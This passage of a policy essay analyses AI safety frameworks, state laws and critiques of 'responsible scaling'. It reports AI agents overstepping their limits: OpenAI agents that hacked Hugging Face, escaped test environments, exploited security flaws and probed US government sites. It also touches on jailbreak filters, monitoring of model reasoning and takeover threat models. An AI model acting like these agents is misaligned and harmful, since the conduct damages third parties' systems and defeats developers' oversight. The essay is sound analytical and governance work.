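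Comparison is even weaker. METR has compared what the frameworks promise, as have Stelling and colleagues, but no outsider has been able to compare systematically what happened under them. California's law partly fixes this, because one office now receives risk summaries from every large developer. Starting in 2027, that office must also publish a yearly report on serious incidents. But the report will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers won't be able to connect an incident with the safeguards that failed to stop it.

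Incident reporting may also leave out the most instructive cases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. OpenAI's agent is not known to have injured anyone when it hacked Hugging Face, so the company would probably have had to report the hack only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. That deception would have had to happen outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

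Voluntary frameworks have been a fairly good way to find out which ideas fail in practice, though they have not been much help in identifying the safest of those that remain. This still helps legislatures, which mostly need to avoid writing the bad ideas into law.

### Whether the copied rules will stay weak

A law based on company documents can have the same gaps as those documents, starting with which risks it covers. Both states define a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or a model escaping control. Karnofsky had warned that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, and that the worst risks might be ones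 nobody had thought of yet. The definition excludes those gradual harms and covers only some of the unforeseen risks. On hacking, it is even narrower than some company frameworks. A cyberattack counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a gang closely directs the model would seem to fall outside the definition.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories in its voluntary framework, though both state laws still list them. It publishes a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Karnofsky's plan depended on lessons from companies' experiments informing the law. If companies do their real thinking in a different document from the one they write for regulators, the regulatory document could become a formality, while the commitments in the other would remain voluntary.

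The laws' lack of detail is a more serious problem. They cover the same topics as the frameworks but leave out what developers have learned about which safeguards work. For example, Anthropic and some other developers already run filters against biological misuse, the kind of tested practice that Karnofsky thought the law should eventually require, but neither state requires them.

An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own rules, which could have produced better findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the audits would start only in 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature removed them anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the state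 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Defenders of the light approach reply that lawmakers can build on a weak duty later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Once every large developer must publish a framework and follow it, a legislature that wants audits or particular safeguards can add them to a system that already works, without deciding again who is covered, where the reports go or who enforces the law. Starting with a demanding law would have been riskier, since Anthropic's experience suggests that some of the requirements would have been wrong.

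How convincing this argument is depends on who can tighten the rules. In California, that is the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Those yearly recommendations deal with definitions, and the department is not instructed to suggest better tests or safeguards.

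New York has made its law easier to tighten. A new state office can add reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature, and from 2028 its yearly report must include any changes to the law it recommends. The office is part of a department that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

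The European approach could become stricter without being amended. If one developer shows that a better filter works, that filter becomes part of the state of the art, and other signatories will find it harder to defend a worse one. This comes closest to what Karnofsky described, because a successful experiment at one company can raise the legal standard for the rest. The approach works this way only if the Commission is prepared to tell a company that its methods have fallen behind.

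There are good reasons to doubt that the American laws will get stricter by themselves. Legislators mostly loosened them between draft and final text. California dropped the audits and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and New York then narrowed its own law to match. Karnofsky favors letting companies go first because every amendment is a new political battle, but that also applies to an amendment that adds an audit. A federal law could also displace both statutes before either state improves its own.

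Companies can weaken their frameworks whenever they like. Neither California nor New York forbids a developer to drop a promised safeguard it considers too expensive, as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days and complies with the weaker version. Lawmakers who want to prevent this will have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. California's first official recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, but they only have to address which models and developers California's law should cover.

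## Frameworks as internal discipline and support for safety staff

A framework can also restrain the company that wrote it, even if no rival or legislator copies it. An engineer who thinks a model needs better filters before launch may have to persuade a manager who has a launch date, a sales forecast and a competitor about to release something similar. That is easier if the engineer can point to a published rule and ask who is willing to break it.

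In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed the goals of its first policy, listing this effect first and calling it "an internal forcing function". It had hoped staff would treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and so build them faster. Karnofsky also put this aim first in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on the policy's rewrite.

### How a rule binds from inside

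Frameworks strengthen internal discipline and support safety staff mainly by tying safeguards to launches. If a company can't release its next model until a filter works, the launch date becomes the filter team's deadline, and managers who want the launch have a reason to lend that team engineers and computing power.

The rule also makes particular executives responsible, and they can't easily blame a misunderstanding between teams later for a decision they signed. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the company had to decide formally whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they weren't, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group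 reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

A written framework also gives directors and recruits commitments they can hold leaders to. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors therefore have to approve any weakening of the rules, so they can't overlook it. A recruit who turned down a rival because of the policy can ask for an explanation if the company later drops the part that persuaded them.

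How well a framework restrains leaders and supports safety staff depends on how much it would cost the company to break or rewrite the rules. Suppose delaying a launch would cost $50 million. Ignoring an employee's emailed objection costs almost nothing, so without a rule the launch goes ahead. If openly breaking a published rule would cost $80 million in resignations, lost customers and bad press, the company waits. But if rewriting the rule would cost only $20 million in the same ways, the company rewrites it and launches. The rule restrains leaders only while breaking it and amending it both cost more than waiting. Competition makes waiting more expensive, so a rule that has worked before may fail when competition intensifies.

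### The activation of May 2025

The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company announced them on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below its weapons threshold. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted to launch without the safeguards, and staff who wanted them did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

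Anthropic had shown this for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, so the company decided to build the safeguards for its next, most advanced model whether or not tests proved them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before its policy required them and expected to need practice. Supporters of frameworks hope for this deadline effect.

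The policy set two broad standards. Anthropic had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities, and it had to keep the model's weights highly protected against most attempts to steal them. The security standard covered attackers such as criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state hackers who targeted Anthropic specifically.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic had in place | Limits at launch |
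|---|---|---|
| Several layers of defense against misuse | Filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterward, and a watch on black markets for jailbreaks | The filters covered only biological weapons |
| Testers who attack the safeguards | Internal attacks and a paid bounty for outside hackers | They found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic identified fixes |
| Prompt repair | A method for generating variants of a new jailbreak and training the filters on them | A repair could take days or weeks |
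| Rules for trusted users | Exemptions from some filters for vetted organizations | Anthropic had to keep monitoring those users |
| Protection of the weights | More than 100 controls, including a second person's approval for access | A new cap on outgoing data was still preliminary |
| 5–10% of employees working on security | 5.2% | The figure included "security-adjacent" roles |

The filters are language models too. Anthropic described which uses it prohibited, which were borderline and which were clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the filters on them. It aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defenses. Its advisers thought that someone making a weapon would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so blocking sustained help mattered more than blocking one answer about the formula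 for sarin. Because the model's weights are enormous, the cap on outgoing data means a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

At launch, Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told the company that it behaved differently from anything they had tested before. Evaluation was still under way, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The company put extensive protections in place because it was unsure, which is more than most critics of self-regulation would predict. It is harder to tell how well the protections would have held against a determined group, because Anthropic itself built them and decided that they met its standard.

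On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic edited a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered insiders who had standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor, although these insiders are the people best placed to steal a model. It may have had good reasons, since insiders are very hard to stop, but the timing suggests that the launch date put pressure on Anthropic to relax the rule as well as on its engineers. Karnofsky later described a partial success on resistance to jailbreaks and a mixture of success and failure on information security.

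### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks by itself. It treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running monitors over conversations. In August it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

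Two competing companies had therefore accepted extra safeguards without proof of danger, each under a rule it had written in advance. This is decent evidence that frameworks act as a forcing function, although both companies might have built some of these filters anyway. Both cases also concern biological weapons, where a developer can prepare a filter and still launch on time. Staff have a much harder job when they want to delay the launch.

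### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols, according to the report as carried by Business Standard (2026).

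OpenAI disputes the claim that it ignores warnings from staff. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to Yang (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. Pusateri also conceded that the company needs to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

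The employees' worry turned out to be justified. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Some of these signs appeared weeks before the breach.

Complaints like these are older than OpenAI's framework. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff took security concerns to the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI adopted its framework about a year after ChatGPT's launch. If it had given security staff much leverage, the warnings of 2026 should have been more effective than the earlier ones, and by these accounts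 they were not. The comparison is rough, though, because warnings that work are rarely leaked or reported.

The wording of the framework may explain part of the failure. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a "High" model needed adequate safeguards before release. Only a model at the next level, "Critical", needed them during development as well. An employee worried about how the company was testing an unreleased "High" model would have had little in that passage to cite. This fits the argument that written rules strengthen the position of staff, but it also shows that when a framework omits a risk, by oversight or by choice, staff can rely only on persuasion.

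### The three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company gave no further details.

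The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each had a different story.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to Chan, Korbak said that OpenAI gave the manner of these communications as the reason for the dismissal, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies while the investigation went on.
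- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehavior. The letter describes this work as coordinated with board members and senior executives, and maintains that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. After opening a sensitive email by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes.

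All three deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the leak damaged their own work.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs to protect confidential information, especially during an inquiry into a security breach, and a researcher can be sincere about safety and still mishandle a document. But whichever account is right, careful staff will stop talking to outside evaluators if they can't tell what their colleagues did wrong. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

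Written rules also helped OpenAI here. It justified the dismissals by citing its policies on sensitive information, which it called clear, while the researchers had to appeal to norms and to what senior colleagues had seemed to support. The one published promise they could rely on was from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In the letter, they urge the company to keep that commitment. This shows how staff can use a public promise as leverage, although these researchers had already lost their jobs.

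Others have given up on changing their company from inside and left. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said in posts that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Leaders take a framework more seriously when they fear that breaking it will cause resignations like this. But each resignation also leaves one fewer critic inside the company to cite the framework in later disputes.

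### When a rule ends the argument

A rule can also weaken the position of the staff it is supposed to help. Once a company has formally found that a model meets the standard, a worried employee has to argue against that finding instead of a manager's opinion. Anthropic's launch filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company was considering extending the filters, but it had already ruled that it met the deployment standard. That ruling would have made it harder for an employee to argue that a filter for nerve agents should come before launch.

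Procedures can also hinder good work. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Meeting the deadline would probably have made the tests worse. The company then extended the interval between tests to six months, which gives testers more time but also lets a model go longer without a check.

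Precise requirements are the easiest for safety staff to cite, but they stop being useful once the company meets them. Once 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security, nobody could use the 5% minimum to ask for more. With a broad standard such as "robust to persistent attempts to misuse", staff can ask whether the company still meets it every time someone finds a new jailbreak. But executives can also interpret a broad standard generously, so it helps staff most when somebody without a stake in the launch decides whether the company has met it. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive was one of the two people who decided.

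Anthropic's 2026 rewrite gives staff less leverage in one respect. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as committing the company to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Many of Anthropic's plans now appear as goals in a public roadmap. The company says these goals "are not hard commitments", but it promises to grade them openly and expects them to work as a forcing function also. An employee can embarrass leaders over a missed goal but can't argue that missing it makes a launch a violation of the policy.

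Early progress on the roadmap shows both tendencies. By April 2026 Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious research projects on information security. That goal was easy to meet, and the company could have stopped there. It replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which give staff a more useful way to measure progress.

### Protection for staff who report breaches

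Staff won't cite a rule if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so. Whistleblower laws used to be of little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. A company that broke its own voluntary framework usually broke no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

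California's SB 53 closed part of the gap, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. The statute bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and who report one to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

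In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

These rules would have done little in the OpenAI cases. The employees who emailed executives complained that nobody acted on their warnings, and a ban on retaliation doesn't require anyone to act on them. The quarterly reports to directors might have helped, but only if the employees had used the formal channel. Korbak was talking to METR, a private organization, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak also described those conversations as ordinary work, so a law about reporting breaches would be a poor fit even if that description is entirely accurate.

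Company policies can cover more than the law does. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its framework and preventing retaliation. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This lets employees raise doubts without accusing anyone, which is useful because Anthropic has found its thresholds to be ambiguous. But the company runs these channels itself, and the policy protects reports about the framework as it currently stands, so when Anthropic turns a commitment into a goal, staff can no longer report a failure to meet it as a violation.

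Neither SB 53 nor a policy on reporting breaches settles what staff may tell an evaluator the company has invited in. That question will come up more often as developers keep their promises to embed outside evaluators. A company could settle it in advance by specifying which evaluators its researchers may talk to, what those researchers may share, and who can approve exceptions.

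## The objection that frameworks make continued scaling look acceptable

Some safety advocates object that frameworks make scaling, the training of ever larger and more capable models, look like an ordinary industrial process with its risks under control. A framework's deadlines and sign-offs only matter to a company that is already building its next model, and these advocates think this concedes the main question, which is whether anyone should be building it.

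Simeon Campos, who was drafting AI standards for European and international bodies, set out the most detailed version of this objection in October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its first policy. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, made the same objection more angrily. The campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, so they see little value in a policy that normally leads to another model.

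### What "responsible scaling" takes for granted

Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" implied that scaling would continue before anyone had run a test, even though a serious safety test might show that a company should stop for years. Campos suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead, with a warning at the top that the measures were probably not enough and that governments should not adopt them as policy. Campos added that if the risk of catastrophe was really about 1%, the accurate name would be "catastrophic scaling".

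The name "scaling policy" has partly gone out of use. Anthropic still uses it for its own framework, but OpenAI never did, and METR now lists such frameworks as "frontier AI safety policies".

Leahy and Gabriel Alfour complained that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress toward human-level AI should already have stopped, but publicly voiced much more support for frameworks than for a halt. This made it harder for people who openly wanted a halt to be heard.

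That is unfair to the two best-known promoters of frameworks. Christiano wrote publicly in the same month that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, described a pause that would end only when developers clearly knew how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and he thought it might have to last decades. But an official who reads only a company's framework will not learn that Christiano and Karnofsky held these views. The evidence that frameworks made officials complacent is mostly anecdotal.

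### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

Campos mainly argued that frameworks do risk management in the wrong order. Dangerous industries usually start by deciding how much risk is tolerable. Engineers then search systematically for what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each failure is, and add safeguards until the risk is below that level. They keep monitoring the risk and report the results to the people exposed to it. The international standard ISO 31000 describes roughly this process for organizations of any kind.

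Nuclear power has numerical safety standards. US regulators require reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year. Utilities ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best plants now running achieve about 1 in a million, by the figures Campos cited.

The first frameworks defined their thresholds by capabilities. ARC Evals, now METR, suggested a threshold for models that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing biological weapons as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why it had to be most of them, and whether a model that did this for only 10% would be fine. Nobody can answer that without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. That could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and if a model did survive,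 outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

Putting a number in a threshold doesn't solve this. Karnofsky's later figure of 10% was the chance that one malicious person would succeed with a model's help. Calculating the risk to the public also requires estimates of how many such people exist, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many people they would kill. Someone must then decide how much risk is too much.

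Suppose the public will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a developer's models cause a catastrophe, and the best estimate of the current risk is 1 in 100. The developer has to reduce the risk a hundredfold. The table shows what different safeguards would achieve.

| Safeguards | Remaining risk per year | Multiple of the tolerable level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| One layer that prevents 90% of catastrophes | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
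| Two layers, the second preventing half of what the first misses | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Two layers, the second preventing 90% of what the first misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Only the last row is good enough, and it is hard to achieve because a trick that gets past one filter will often help with the next. The last three rows look the same under a capability threshold without a number, because in each the model has crossed the threshold, the company has added safeguards, and the launch goes ahead.

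A single company can't properly set the tolerable level of risk either. If the public will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from the whole industry, and twelve developers share that risk equally, each developer's share is only about 1 in 120,000 a year.

The obvious reply is that nobody knows the current risk. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1%, up to 5%. But these were people Campos knew, and a different group might have given far lower numbers. The few years since then without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the true risk. If the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the necessary reduction could be anywhere from tenfold to a thousandfold, and a company could pick the estimate that suited it.

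Campos answered that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when there were too few accidents to count, and that they became better at estimating with practice. For AI, Campos proposed that an independent panel estimate risks such as the yearly chance that China or Russia would steal an ASL-3 model, and the consequences if they did. This is a good answer to the complaint that the numbers would be rough, since critics can attack a rough number much more easily than the word "unlikely". But it deals less well with the problem that AI is poorly understood. A nuclear engineer can measure how often a pump fails and work out what happens next, while Campos conceded that nobody knows how AI models work inside.

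Campos also objected that frameworks had no procedure for finding unforeseen dangers. At Fukushima several things failed at once, and the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed such an accident was possible. The Hugging Face breach supports this criticism because it combined hacking, escape from a test and coordination among many agents. A list of separate capabilities is a poor way to anticipate that combination.

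Campos's last major objection was to what the post called the "white knight clause". The ARC Evals proposal allowed a company to exceed its own limits if it believed that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead, as long as it justified this to its board, its employees and the authorities. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a weaker version. Campos argued that every developer thinks it is one of the good ones, so every developer could use the clause.

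Events have supported this objection. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and in the November essay Amodei argued against stopping, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But the February rewrite also made it clearer, as Campos had asked, that the company's own measures might not be enough, because it separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

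### Who has to prove what

Under a typical framework, the company continues until a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. Campos wanted the opposite default, where a developer must show that the risk is tolerable before it continues. Under that rule, the less a developer understands its model, the harder it should be to continue.

The two defaults can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose 1 in 10 new models is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A company that stops only when a test finds danger will go ahead, while one that has to show the chance is below 0.1% must wait for a test that misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models.

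Companies have moved some way toward Campos's default. The main example is the precautionary safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI turned on in 2025, but these applied only to the release of a model. The critics wanted companies to prove safety before training the next model, which would be far more expensive.

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accept the principle. They propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also propose "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of having no limits. That is harsh, but the proposal needs someone other than the developer to decide which safeguards are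 sufficient, and an evolving limit may rise with each new model. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the critics and OpenAI still disagree about the default.

### "Pauses done right"

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), replied to the critics that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it. A framework can state that condition by telling developers to stop at a certain capability and resume when certain safeguards exist. Hubinger argued that anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic at the time. He thought the best way to get even a permanent stop would be a framework with conditions that no developer could meet.

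Testers can check fairly reliably whether a model is capable of something dangerous, such as copying itself to other computers, by training it to try. That is enough while models are too weak to take over from humans. Once models are strong enough, developers need to know whether they would try to take over, and nobody has a reliable test for that. In the final stage of Hubinger's plan, frameworks would require such a test but openly leave it unspecified until researchers understood the inside of a model well enough to design one. A developer whose models became strong enough before then would have to stop scaling and work on understanding them.

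One participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue, described Anthropic's policy as basically an IOU on the most important questions. Hubinger thought leaving them open was honest, but this only works if the company actually stops scaling when it reaches them. A reader who replied to *RSPs are pauses done right* worried instead that people under pressure for concrete proposals would answer such questions with only the appearance of understanding, focusing on what they could already test and forgetting how much they couldn't.

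Hubinger also argued that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future profits than present ones, so they will accept strict rules about models that don't exist yet. This is probably true, and it helps explain why companies agreed to frameworks but not to a pause. It is also a serious weakness in the plan, because by the time a strict rule applies, the profits are real and the company has the same reason to refuse that it would have had at the start.

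Another reader reviewed the post at the start of 2025 and concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", although policies imposed through international regulation might be. More than a year after its first policy, even Anthropic had not written the requirements for the level above ASL-3. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of the plan. He is right, but then the post's title is true only of frameworks that governments enforce.

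Christiano made a more modest defense, arguing that frameworks were compatible with a pause and made one more likely if safeguards fell behind, because they named the conditions under which a company would have to stop. If protective measures didn't improve, Christiano thought the only question was when development should pause. But Christiano was unsure that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would reduce the risk, because chip production would continue, so developers could catch up quickly afterward, and some work might move to countries with weaker rules. Christiano thought a lasting global pause that included chip production would be safer but very hard to achieve, and didn't want it to be the only option.

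Christiano estimated that a very good framework might reduce risk tenfold. In the example above, that would bring a risk of 1 in 100 down to 1 in 1,000, still ten times the tolerable level. Christiano acknowledged that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible", and that the name might be wrong. So he and Campos largely agreed that frameworks were insufficient, but disagreed about whether an insufficient framework was a step toward something better.

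Hubinger told Campos much the same thing, and suggested that their real disagreement was about how fast AI would develop. If it develops gradually, governments will have many chances to tighten an early rule, but if it develops very fast, the first weak rule may be the only one. Hubinger expected governments to have many more chances.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

OpenAI was the first developer to pause training of its most advanced models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had done so, and had shifted resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

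In mid-September Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, citing the recent acceleration in AI research and the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt in the breach, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Campos had reasoned the same way in 2023, arguing that small failures are warnings of large ones. Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but on that timetable governments would have few of the later chances that Hubinger was counting on.

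White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, although Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI faster. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman was careful to say that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Amodei had likewise said that it did not mean halting training.

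OpenAI nevertheless halted training again less than two weeks later, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

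At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Constantin reported that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and not a response to an incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

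These events count against one part of the objection. If frameworks had convinced the industry that scaling was under control, the companies that wrote the first ones would probably not be asking for a slowdown. Amodei also answers those who wanted to pause in 2023 by arguing that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but it would have been a very risky plan for deciding when to stop, because it required developers to keep scaling until their models were dangerous enough to learn from, then slow down before they could cause a catastrophe, with competitors close behind.

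On the larger question, the events of 2026 mostly support the critics. The leading companies scaled under published frameworks for about three years, until a real breach and a sudden acceleration in research changed their minds. OpenAI's two halts each followed an incident. The best evidence for the other side is that Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The threshold may well have influenced that decision, but Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a first step toward a legal speed limit.

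The slowdown is also small. Amodei said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That gap is a fair measure of what Anthropic is giving up, but the extra year or two is a better comparison for the public.

Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), made a similar calculation for the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström compared this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour, when the driver should stop the car. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which is at least four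 times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone. Over the same six generations, those waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei said was needed. Both totals are generous because they assume no other progress during the waits.

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do, since a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to set an example, because other companies then copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. Anthropic's defenders can reply that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited AI's self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

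Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If the company had published the level of risk it considers tolerable, as Campos asked in 2023, outsiders would have some way to tell when it had reached that point.

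## The objection that frameworks are safety-washing

Campos and Häggström take the companies' promises seriously and find them too weak. Other critics think the promises are mostly publicity. They call this safety-washing, which means using statements about safety to gain a reputation for caution that a company's conduct doesn't justify.

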